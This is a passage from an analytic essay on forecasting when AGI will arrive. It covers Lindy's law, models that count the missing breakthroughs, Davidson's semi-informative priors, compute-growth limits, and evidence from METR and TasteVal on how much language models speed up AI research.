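|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 12 years |
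| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander chooses a row by asking how much AGI will have in common with LLMs. He thinks it will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. LeCun accepts deep learning but not LLMs, which suggests the nine-year row. Marcus wants to combine deep learning with something else, so 16 years may fit his view better. Someone who thinks the field has been on the wrong track since before 2010 could reasonably use the last row, which gives a median in the 2080s.

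The law also uses only the time since the last advance. In 2009, 42 years after the multi-layer perceptron, it would have given a median wait of 42 years for the next great advance, but Alexander dates deep learning to 2010. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given a median wait of one year for another advance as large, but his list has none since. Using the whole record gives a steadier estimate. If deep learning and the transformer count as two equal advances in the 59 years since 1967, the chance of waiting more than *t* years becomes (59/(59 + *t*))³, because each advance in the period raises the power by one. The median is then 15 years, with a 25 per cent chance of an advance within six. Those figures are close to Alexander's for deep learning, but the chance of waiting more than 50 years drops from 24 to 16 per cent.

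Alexander thinks Lindy's law is too cautious, if anything. Later ideas may be harder to find than earlier ones, but a growing field has more people looking, and he believes the two effects usually cancel out. AI has gained researchers unusually fast. His argument leaves out the possibility that the next advance as large as the transformer won't be the one AGI needs. If each such advance has only a one-in-three chance of being the last one needed, AGI will take three of them on average.

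### From a first paper to a finished system

Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate when somebody will invent the new paradigm, but developers will then need time to make it work. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. A similar delay for the new paradigm would move Alexander's two estimates of when the chance reaches 25 per cent from three and five years to eight and ten. He expects a shorter delay because developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and the computing power for the next method already exists.

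In an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about how long a new paradigm would take to mature, one participant cited the seven years from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 to GPT-5. A critic of short timelines replied with two longer gaps. Backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, dates from 1970, and the critic counted 41 years from then to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous. The critic also counted 73 years from the first artificial neurons in 1943 to AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, but admitted that nobody knows which comparison is the right one.

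These gaps measure the time from when an idea first appears to when it succeeds, so they cannot simply replace Alexander's nine or sixteen years. For much of the 41 years, computers were too slow and data too scarce for backpropagation to work well, and a new method would not have that problem today. The idea needed for AGI may also be decades old. If it appeared in an obscure paper in 2005, a 41-year gap would end in 2046, rather than in 2067 as it would for an idea that first appeared in 2026.

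Byrnes thinks ten or twenty years could be ample time for the whole process, from invention to scaling, though he claims only that nobody can be confident it won't be enough. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he argues that the AI of 2023 hardly resembled the AI of ten or twenty years before, so nobody should expect the field to look familiar ten or twenty years later. He also expects scaling to be quick. He estimates that a human brain does fewer calculations per second than one good graphics chip, and that with better algorithms the computing power behind GPT-4 would be plenty for transformative AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that matching a brain would take 100,000 such chips, so they disagree with Byrnes about scaling as much as about the search for the breakthrough.

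If a far better paradigm were within reach, somebody might already have found it. Byrnes addresses this objection in *Foom and doom 1*, conceding that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make a sudden leap that was possible years earlier. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, show that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. But few people were trying to improve suitcases, whereas thousands of researchers want a better AI method. The objection therefore has some force against a breakthrough that is both simple and cheap to test, but less against one that looks worse than LLMs until someone spends heavily on it.

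Alexander expects developers to spend that money once LLMs stop improving with scale. He predicts that after a few months of confusion, they would try the alternatives they already have, and progress would resume from where LLMs stopped. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Demski treats the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as evidence that the leading companies can change methods when the old ones bring diminishing returns. But o1 was an LLM trained in a new way, so it is weaker evidence that the same companies could quickly adopt a design that makes much of their existing software useless.

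### Counting the missing ideas

Forecasters who agree with Benson-Tilsen that some ideas about intelligence are still missing can try to count the missing ones. Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) gives examples of ideas researchers already have, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training).

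Suppose researchers find the missing ideas one after another, at random times but on average one every seven years. The wait for *k* ideas then follows what statisticians call an Erlang distribution:

P(*T* ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2! + … + *x*^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!), where *x* = *t*/7

The median wait is 32.7 years if five ideas are missing and 25.7 years if four are. An LLM that supplies one of the five therefore shortens the median wait by seven years and raises the chance of AGI within 15 years from 7 to 17 per cent.

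That saves more time than the latest-date rule would. Suppose researchers can work on all five ideas at once, and each takes 16 years on average. The median wait is again about 32.7 years, but finishing one idea now saves only 3.3 years, because the other four were already under way. So LLM progress shortens the wait about twice as much if researchers have to work on the ideas one after another.

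Nobody knows whether the number of missing ideas is five or whether the interval between them is seven years. Benson-Tilsen suggests a mixture of Erlang distributions, one for each possible number of ideas, weighted by how likely that number is. The forecaster would then stretch the result to allow for how many people will be doing original research. Benson-Tilsen has not calculated such a model. His rough guesses from July 2023 are a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years, another 40 to 45 per cent over the 45 years after that, and a median of about 2075. AGI here means a system that affects the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out. This is a more demanding standard than automating office work.

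The five-idea example gives a chance similar to Benson-Tilsen's for the first 15 years, but its chance within 60 years is 93 per cent, far above Benson-Tilsen's total of roughly half. Benson-Tilsen must therefore give considerable weight to longer lists of ideas or slower discovery. The guesses also include the possibilities that civilisation collapses or that governments agree not to build AGI.

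Several people have argued that the list of missing breakthroughs must be short. One commenter reasoned that there can't be many separate, extremely hard obstacles, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. Another, Nick Tarleton, found it strange to suppose that the missing concepts could take several decades when AI is already valuable enough to attract enormous effort. Benson-Tilsen compared the task to making an organism. The biologist Craig Venter's team made a partly synthetic living cell by copying DNA sequences from existing life, and designing one from scratch would be far harder. Tarleton replied that AI developers don't start from scratch either, since they have training data. Benson-Tilsen thinks the data contains very little information about how the minds that produced it work, much as metal prices contain little information about how to build a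 casting machine.

The researcher Carl Shulman gives a different reason to expect AGI soon. Computing power for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history, so developers are moving quickly through the range that AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but objects that it works only if every necessary input is growing. Original thought about intelligence is a necessary input that has grown much less than computing power. Many new researchers follow the same fashions, and adding people can barely speed up insights that each depend on the last. This also weakens Alexander's claim that a bigger field makes up for harder problems.

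Someone who forecasts AGI by counting the missing breakthroughs has to decide which LLM results show that one has been made. Benson-Tilsen named a few that would count: creating many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, doing insightful science independently, or matching the performance of current LLMs with 1/300 of the training data. The 2026 proofs show that LLMs can have original ideas, but they do not clearly meet any of these tests. A forecaster who accepts the tests would have little reason to lower the count yet, but could reasonably become less sure of it.

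In later comments on the essay, Benson-Tilsen called it overconfident to hold a median forecast of 2029 for AGI without decisive private knowledge, and equally overconfident to put the chance of AGI by 2029 below 0.05 per cent.

### Research as a lottery

Forecasters can also avoid judging how many ideas are missing. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asks what chance this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

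The starting point is a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures and no successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that this is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 20 per cent chance of success in the next 16 years. Lindy's law with a 64-year clock gives the same answer, as expected, since *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* starts from Laplace's rule.

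The rule gives absurd results for the beginning of the period. In 1956 it would have put the chance of AGI at 50 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent in the first ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly, so Davidson replaces the rule with a more general formula for the chance of success on the next try:

E(*p*) = 1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The chance of success on the first try is 1/*N*, and *n* is the number of failures since. The number of "virtual successes", *v*, controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate, and Davidson usually sets it to 1. With a central estimate of 1 in 300 for the first year, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. The absence of AGI so far is therefore weak evidence that it is far away. Someone whose forecast for 2036 is much below 5 per cent must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands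 of years.

The first-try probability matters most in the calculation and is the hardest number to estimate. Davidson compares AGI with other ambitious technologies, with inventions that transformed work, and with famous mathematical conjectures. Eleven major research efforts took a median of 75 years to succeed, which would suggest a first-try probability of about 1 in 76. But a list of successes leaves out failed projects, and inventions that change work as much as AGI would are rarer. Davidson settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and calls all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

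The probability also depends on what counts as one try. Davidson considers calendar years, growth in the total amount of research done, and growth in the computing power used to train the largest system. The last two give higher probabilities because both inputs were growing quickly.

| What counts as one try | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
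| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson gives the three versions equal weight and assigns a 10 per cent probability to AGI being impossible. The resulting probability of AGI is 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because AGI never had a clear "first trial". Davidson's partial answer is that if a forecaster chooses the chance of success over the first 20 years, say 10 per cent, the results barely depend on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. The forecaster still has to justify the figure chosen for those 20 years.

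Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These give a much lower chance of AGI in the first decades, but their estimates later come within a factor of two of the simple model's, because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain. Benson-Tilsen claims to know a little about how many remain, having looked at current systems and concluded that some ideas are missing.

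The method takes no account of how capable AI has become, so GPT-4 and the Riemann proof would not change its forecast. The data centres behind them would raise the forecast in the third version, where every increase in computing power adds more tries. Davidson intends the result as a starting point for forecasters to adjust in light of other evidence. If LLM progress is four times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that does not, an 8 per cent probability of AGI by that date rises to 26 per cent. If it is twice as likely, the probability rises to 15 per cent.

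### Two routes at once

A forecaster need not decide whether LLMs are enough. Let *p* be the probability that they are, once developers have made the improvements already under way, and suppose AGI is then equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. Otherwise it needs a breakthrough as large as deep learning, with the 16-year version of Lindy's law and, for simplicity, no delay between invention and AGI. For any *t* up to ten years,

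P(*T* ≤ *t*) = *p* × *t*/10 + (1 − *p*) × *t*/(16 + *t*)

After ten years the LLM route contributes its full *p* and can add nothing more.

| Probability that LLMs suffice | AGI within 5 years | Within 10 years | Median wait | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 38% | 16 years | 24% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 57% | 8.5 years | 17% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 75% | 6.4 years | 10% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 94% | 5.3 years | 2% |

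Impressive results from LLMs might persuade someone to raise *p* from 0.3 to 0.6. The median wait would then fall from 8.5 to 6.4 years, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years would fall from 17 to 10 per cent. The forecast would change much more for someone who had given LLMs no chance, because raising *p* from 0 to just 0.3 nearly halves the median wait.

Suppose ten years pass without AGI, so the LLM route has failed and only the search for a breakthrough remains. By then that search will have lasted 26 years, so the median wait is another 26 years, whether *p* was originally 0.3 or 0.9. If LLM progress raises *p*, AGI by 2036 becomes more likely, and the probabilities of all later dates fall by the same proportion. People who disagree about LLMs can therefore agree on what to expect if the next ten years bring no AGI.

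The model also shows why a forecast of early AGI can abruptly shift to a much later date. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.6 has a median date of about 2033. After nine years without AGI, their probability that LLMs suffice has fallen to 19 per cent, and their median date has moved to about 2051. This change follows directly from the original forecast, although an observer might accuse the forecaster of repeatedly postponing AGI.

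LLM progress leaves the forecast for distant dates unchanged only if it provides no evidence about the breakthrough route. If it also persuaded the forecaster that large advances come more often, reducing the median wait on that route from 16 years to nine, the later forecast would change too. With *p* still at 0.3, the overall median wait would fall to 6.7 years and the chance of waiting more than 50 years to 11 per cent, nearly the same effect as doubling *p*. After ten years without AGI, the median remaining wait would be 19 years instead of 26. The third premise, that LLMs are weak evidence about other technologies, therefore matters most for people who already doubt that LLMs will be enough.

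### Fast growth that may end around 2030

The assumption that the LLM route succeeds at a steady rate for ten years may also be wrong. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AI is most likely to reach the critical level while its inputs are growing fastest, and that this growth can last only until sometime between 2028 and 2032.

Todd estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increased effective computing power 12-fold a year. At that pace, developers could repeat the 300,000-fold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about five years. If computing power and algorithms each improved by only 50 per cent a year, the same increase would take more than 15 years.

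Todd expected shortages of money, electricity, chip-making capacity and researchers. A training run in 2028 might cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford, but the next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions. AI chips might use 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would use 40 per cent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, but producing 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. Algorithms also become harder to improve, so steady progress needs a research workforce that keeps doubling. The supply of talented people is limited.

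Todd saw two likely outcomes. Either AI becomes good enough to take over much of AI research before growth slows, or it remains a powerful tool for well-defined tasks and progress becomes much slower. Todd gave them roughly even odds, though the estimate ranged from 30 to 80 per cent on different days.

In Davidson's third version of the argument, each 1 per cent increase in computing power is one try. If growth slowed from fourfold a year to 50 per cent a year, the number of tries would fall from about 139 a year to 41, and the annual chance of AGI would fall by about 70 per cent. If the annual chance stays at 8 per cent, the median wait is 8.3 years. If it drops to 2 per cent after six years, the median wait is 15.6 years, even though the forecast for the first six years is the same.

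Todd's argument applies strongly to the LLM route to AGI but only partly to the search for a breakthrough. If AGI mainly needs more computing power and engineering, the years before 2032 really are unusual. If it needs a series of new concepts, as Benson-Tilsen believes, the present boom raises the annual chance of AGI less than Todd supposes, and the end of the boom would lower it less. Alexander thinks a slowdown in LLMs would send developers looking for alternatives, which is another reason to expect a gentler fall.

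### The update from GPT-5

A real forecast changed much as the two-route model suggests after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, which could happen before AGI. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt estimated a 25 per cent chance of full automation by the start of 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered these estimates to 15 and 45 per cent.

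The main evidence was METR's measure of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Historically it had doubled about every 210 days, and in 2025 it was doubling about every 135. Despite this faster growth, the sudden jump to eight-hour tasks that Greenblatt had thought plausible by then had not happened. For AI to complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and Greenblatt gave that only about a 25 per cent chance. Even then, automating all of AI research would probably take well over another year.

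The same observations gave Greenblatt a reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033. Progress had stayed on or above its long-term trend, which made it safer to extend the trend for several more years and less likely that AI had reached a ceiling soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt thought the lack of a jump outweighed this, so the 2033 estimate still fell, but only by five percentage points.

The later part of Greenblatt's forecast barely changed after GPT-5. The earlier figures implied that if full automation had not happened by the start of 2029, there was a 33 per cent chance of it in the next four years. The updated figures implied 35 per cent. Nearly all the lost probability came from the earliest dates, which a disappointing year affects most.

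In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to just under 30. This was after new models completed software projects that would take people months or years, provided that the AI could easily test its own work. Greenblatt found that the models' judgement on less clearly defined tasks was still poor and was improving more slowly. If poor judgement on such tasks is holding AI research back, faster coding will speed up full automation less than the size of those projects suggests.

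## How language models speed up or hold back the missing technologies

The fourth premise is that LLMs do little to bring the missing technologies closer. It could be false even if no LLM ever becomes AGI, because a model that cannot learn on the job might still write most of the code for one that can. Such help would speed up the development of a new training method more than the construction of a chip factory, because coding is a much larger part of the work. LLMs could also delay AGI if they draw people and money away from the method that will eventually produce it.

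### A forecast from coding speed

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a model that uses AI's effect on programming speed to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An earlier version of the model based this forecast on METR's time horizons. But nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so in 2026 the group began to give most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a kind of work.

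An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The model therefore tracks uplift minus one, which is the gain from AI, and in its simplest form assumes that this gain grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* today, the gain doubles every *d* months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait in months is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, chose median inputs of 2 for today's uplift, 20 for the uplift at the Automated Coder and five months for the doubling time. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The full model also allows for changes in computing power, the human workforce and AI's own contribution to research. It gives similar results, although its median case requires an uplift of 32, for which the simple formula gives 25 months.

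An Automated Coder would not necessarily be AGI, since its definition covers only programming. Its relevance to the fourth premise depends on how much it would help people invent the technologies still missing.

### How much faster people work now

METR ran the best-known experiments on coding uplift. In early 2025 it asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers working on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first study needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers needed 4 per cent less. These savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, and either could be due to chance.

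The second experiment probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR therefore thinks its figures are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers with deliberately generous assumptions, and still finds a speed-up of only 20 per cent.

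The experiment also used tools from late 2025. If the gain above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo assumes, METR's upper figure of 1.2 in November 2025 would have grown to 1.7 by August 2026, which is closer to Kokotajlo's 2. The lower figure would have reached only 1.14.

People who estimate their own uplift give higher numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might quickly build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken weeks but adds little to the project. Even the lower estimates may be too high. In the early 2025 experiment, developers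 overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey.

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect, with an average productivity uplift of 4x in an internal Slack poll of 130 people about the company's Mythos model in April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the meaning of this figure is unclear. Taken literally, it means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour.

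Kokotajlo uses the company's polls mainly to estimate how fast the gain from AI help (uplift minus 1) is growing. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain doubled about every two months, or every three and a half after a correction for Mythos being ahead of the company's trend. If employees exaggerate the gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time is still correct. Kokotajlo's estimate is five months, partly because colleagues think growth is slower. METR's survey supports their view. Its respondents put the value of AI help at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times a year later, a doubling time of about seven months. They expected only 2.5 times by March 2027, which would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

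The latest figure from Anthropic is higher still. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12.

| Uplift today | Where the figure comes from | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's experiment, new developers | 44 |
| 1.2 | METR's experiment, returning developers | 33 |
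| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |
| 12 | Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 4 |

The table treats each figure as today's uplift and keeps the doubling time at five months. Halving the starting uplift adds only five months, so even the lowest estimate puts the Automated Coder less than two years later than Kokotajlo's does. The forecast therefore depends more on whether the uplift keeps doubling than on where it starts. If uplift keeps growing at the slow rate that respondents to METR's survey expect for the coming year, it would take more than seven years to rise from 2 to 20.

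### From faster researchers to faster progress

Speeding up programmers matters only if it speeds up discoveries. A METR team spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Globaia adds that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

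Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

A doubling would still be far more than many people expected. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period in which effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, grew as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought algorithms and training methods were much more likely to accelerate than the supply of chips.

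Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in human work. Progress comes from using more computing power and from finding better algorithms. If only the search for algorithms has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when people work faster, so by now the necessary speed-up may be around 10 times. Cotra notes that this fits well with the staff's estimate of 12.

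The agreement is less impressive if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computers. METR excluded faster growth in the computing power used for training, but experiments use computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing stayed the same, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If research computing doubled too, labour productivity would only have to double. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers start working faster has good reason to buy them more computing power, and estimates that AI itself would then account for less than half of the acceleration.

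LLMs seem to be speeding up at least one kind of AI research, which counts against the fourth premise. But the evidence comes from a company improving LLMs, and mostly from tasks with clear answers. LLMs would probably also help people who work on continual learning, since that too is software that runs on the same chips, but they would help less if nobody knows what software to write.

### Choosing what to try

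AI researchers use "research taste" for the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures the last two. The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, each with a fixed problem and a score to improve. In an example task that is not part of the benchmark, the AI must choose 500 million tokens of training text from a messy collection of about five billion in nine languages, so that a small model learns to predict text in all nine well. The AI being tested describes experiments and interprets the results. Another AI writes and runs the code, which separates the tested AI's judgement from its programming skill.

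Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same AI programmer and the same limit of 40 hours on one H100 chip. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. The best model, Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95 per cent interval for this estimate is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost an average of $282 for the model and $9,123 for a person.

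The models' efficiency, meaning how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. The first trend greatly helps a company that wants a cheaper or slightly better LLM, but the second matters more to someone searching for a method that goes beyond today's best.

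None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component that was new to the research literature. They also found no inventions in about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts. The human experts did not invent anything in these tasks either. About 72 per cent of their submissions combined known components, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent changed a component. A week with one chip and a fixed target is evidently not enough for anyone to invent something. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that LLMs can speed up improvements to the present paradigm, but almost no evidence about whether they can find another.

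The fixed score also helps the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop could be chance, and the experts had not faced the harder version. But people looking for a new paradigm usually don't know how their work will be scored either, or are worse off, because nobody has agreed on a test that an early version should pass. When Jaffe and Sherburn fed their results into the AI Futures model, the chance that improving taste alone leads to runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. That calculation assumes that the ability to choose problems, which TasteVal does not test, improves just as quickly.

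Two other papers look at the choice of ideas more directly. *IdeaTaste (2026)* gave six LLMs the research literature up to 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models often chose the directions and tasks that researchers went on to pursue, but seldom the concrete approaches. This comparison would count a brilliant idea that no human had as a miss, so experts also judged proposals without knowing who had written them. They rated AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success, and rated the ideas that no human paper shared lowest.

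*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas (2026)* finds that LLMs' ideas cover a much narrower range than people's, even though single ideas can look as new and feasible as an expert's. This matters when nobody knows where to look, because a thousand copies of one model may all try similar ideas, much as Benson-Tilsen complains that new human researchers follow the same fashions. The mathematical results of 2026 show that a model can produce a rare good idea, but a mathematician can recognise a proof at once, while a promising new AI design may look like a failure until somebody has spent years on it.

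### The work that stays slow

If AI makes a share *f* of a project *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If half the work is done 20 times as fast, the whole job goes only 1.9 times as fast, and even finishing that half instantly would only double the speed. If nine tenths of the work is done 20 times as fast, the whole job goes 6.9 times as fast.

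For the fourth premise, the share of research that language models speed up matters more than how much they speed it up. In the earlier example, AGI needs five more ideas, researchers find one every seven years on average, and the median wait is 32.7 years. The table shows how that wait would change if language models made part of that research 20 times faster from today.

| Share of the research that AI speeds up 20 times | Overall speed-up | Median wait for five ideas |
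|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 32.7 years |
| 20% | 1.2 | 26.5 years |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17.2 years |
| 90% | 6.9 | 4.7 years |

One of the upper rows applies if new ideas come mainly from slow, solitary thought, and one of the lower rows if they come from trying many things on a computer. The fourth premise is defensible only in the first case, and even then LLMs would save six years.

Economists call the slow steps "weak links". In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on the tasks an economy does well than on essential ones that are hard to improve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which models machines gradually taking over tasks in production and research. In the model, growth speeds up so slowly that output in 2040 is only about 4 per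 cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

A similar dispute concerns *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect technology to advance much faster once the two are of similar size. A cognitive science researcher objected that this comparison counts AI's yearly gains in computing power and methods but ignores improvements in human scientists' tools. The critic also doubted the evidence that better software leads to still better software, because it came from four narrow fields and in one case covered only four years. The critic knew of no case in which LLMs had significantly sped up scientific research, but they have since done so in mathematics, in 2026.

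One of the two authors replied by accepting part of the weak-link argument. If some tasks take up a fifth of a researcher's time, doing them a thousand times as fast makes the researcher only 25 per cent faster. The author gave perhaps a 40 per cent chance that AI could set off an explosion of progress through software alone, but thought technology could still advance much faster even if AI did not become superhuman at everything.

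How much weak links hold back research depends on whether plentiful work can replace scarce work. Amdahl's law assumes that it cannot, because every step still has to happen. Greenblatt's formula assumes that it partly can, so 20 times as much labour with the same computers gives 5.2 times as much progress, and more labour always helps. TasteVal offers a little evidence of replacement. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, it wrote down predictions, set conditions in advance for abandoning experiments and used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently, although this result could be chance. A researcher who can predict the outcome of an experiment does not need to run it. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's score and the best possible prediction. On the present trend, they would close 90 per cent of it by late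 2030.

Physical work is harder to replace with thought. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times as fast as the best human team, so a twentyfold speed-up in robotics programming is realistic. If programming is half of the work, and the other half (building robots, breaking them and testing them in real homes) doesn't speed up, robotics would go 1.9 times as fast. The physical work may also take less time, because simulation can replace some of the testing and a company can test hundreds of robots at once.

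AI has less room to speed up the building of a chip factory. Suppose a factory takes four years, with six months for design and the rest for construction, equipment and trial production. An AI that does the design 20 times as fast cuts the total to about three and a half years. Laboratory work has similar limits. If the missing idea depends on experiments with living brains or on a new material for chips, researchers still have to wait for cells to grow or samples to come out of the furnace.

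The fourth premise is therefore strongest for definitions of AGI that require robots and a huge expansion of chip production, and weakest for definitions that require only desk work. Continual learning, long-term planning and reliability are mostly problems of writing software and running it in data centres.

### Whether language models crowd out other methods

François Chollet, who created the ARC test of abstract puzzles, told Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had probably set back AGI by five to ten years. His reasons were that leading laboratories had stopped publishing their best research and that excitement about LLMs had drawn almost everyone away from other approaches.

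The complaint about secrecy is easy to support. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, which researchers at Google had openly published. In 2026 Anthropic said its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If one of its researchers discovers part of a new paradigm, people outside the company may not learn of it for years. But secrecy probably slows rival LLM companies too, so it does not hold back only the alternatives to LLMs.

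In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees with Chollet that leading laboratories will not risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still improve with scale. He does not consider this much of a loss, because he expects the laboratories to turn quickly to ideas they already have once LLMs stall. His reply works if those ideas are nearly ready, but if an alternative first needs ten years of work by a few hundred people, neglecting it today will delay it however much money arrives later.

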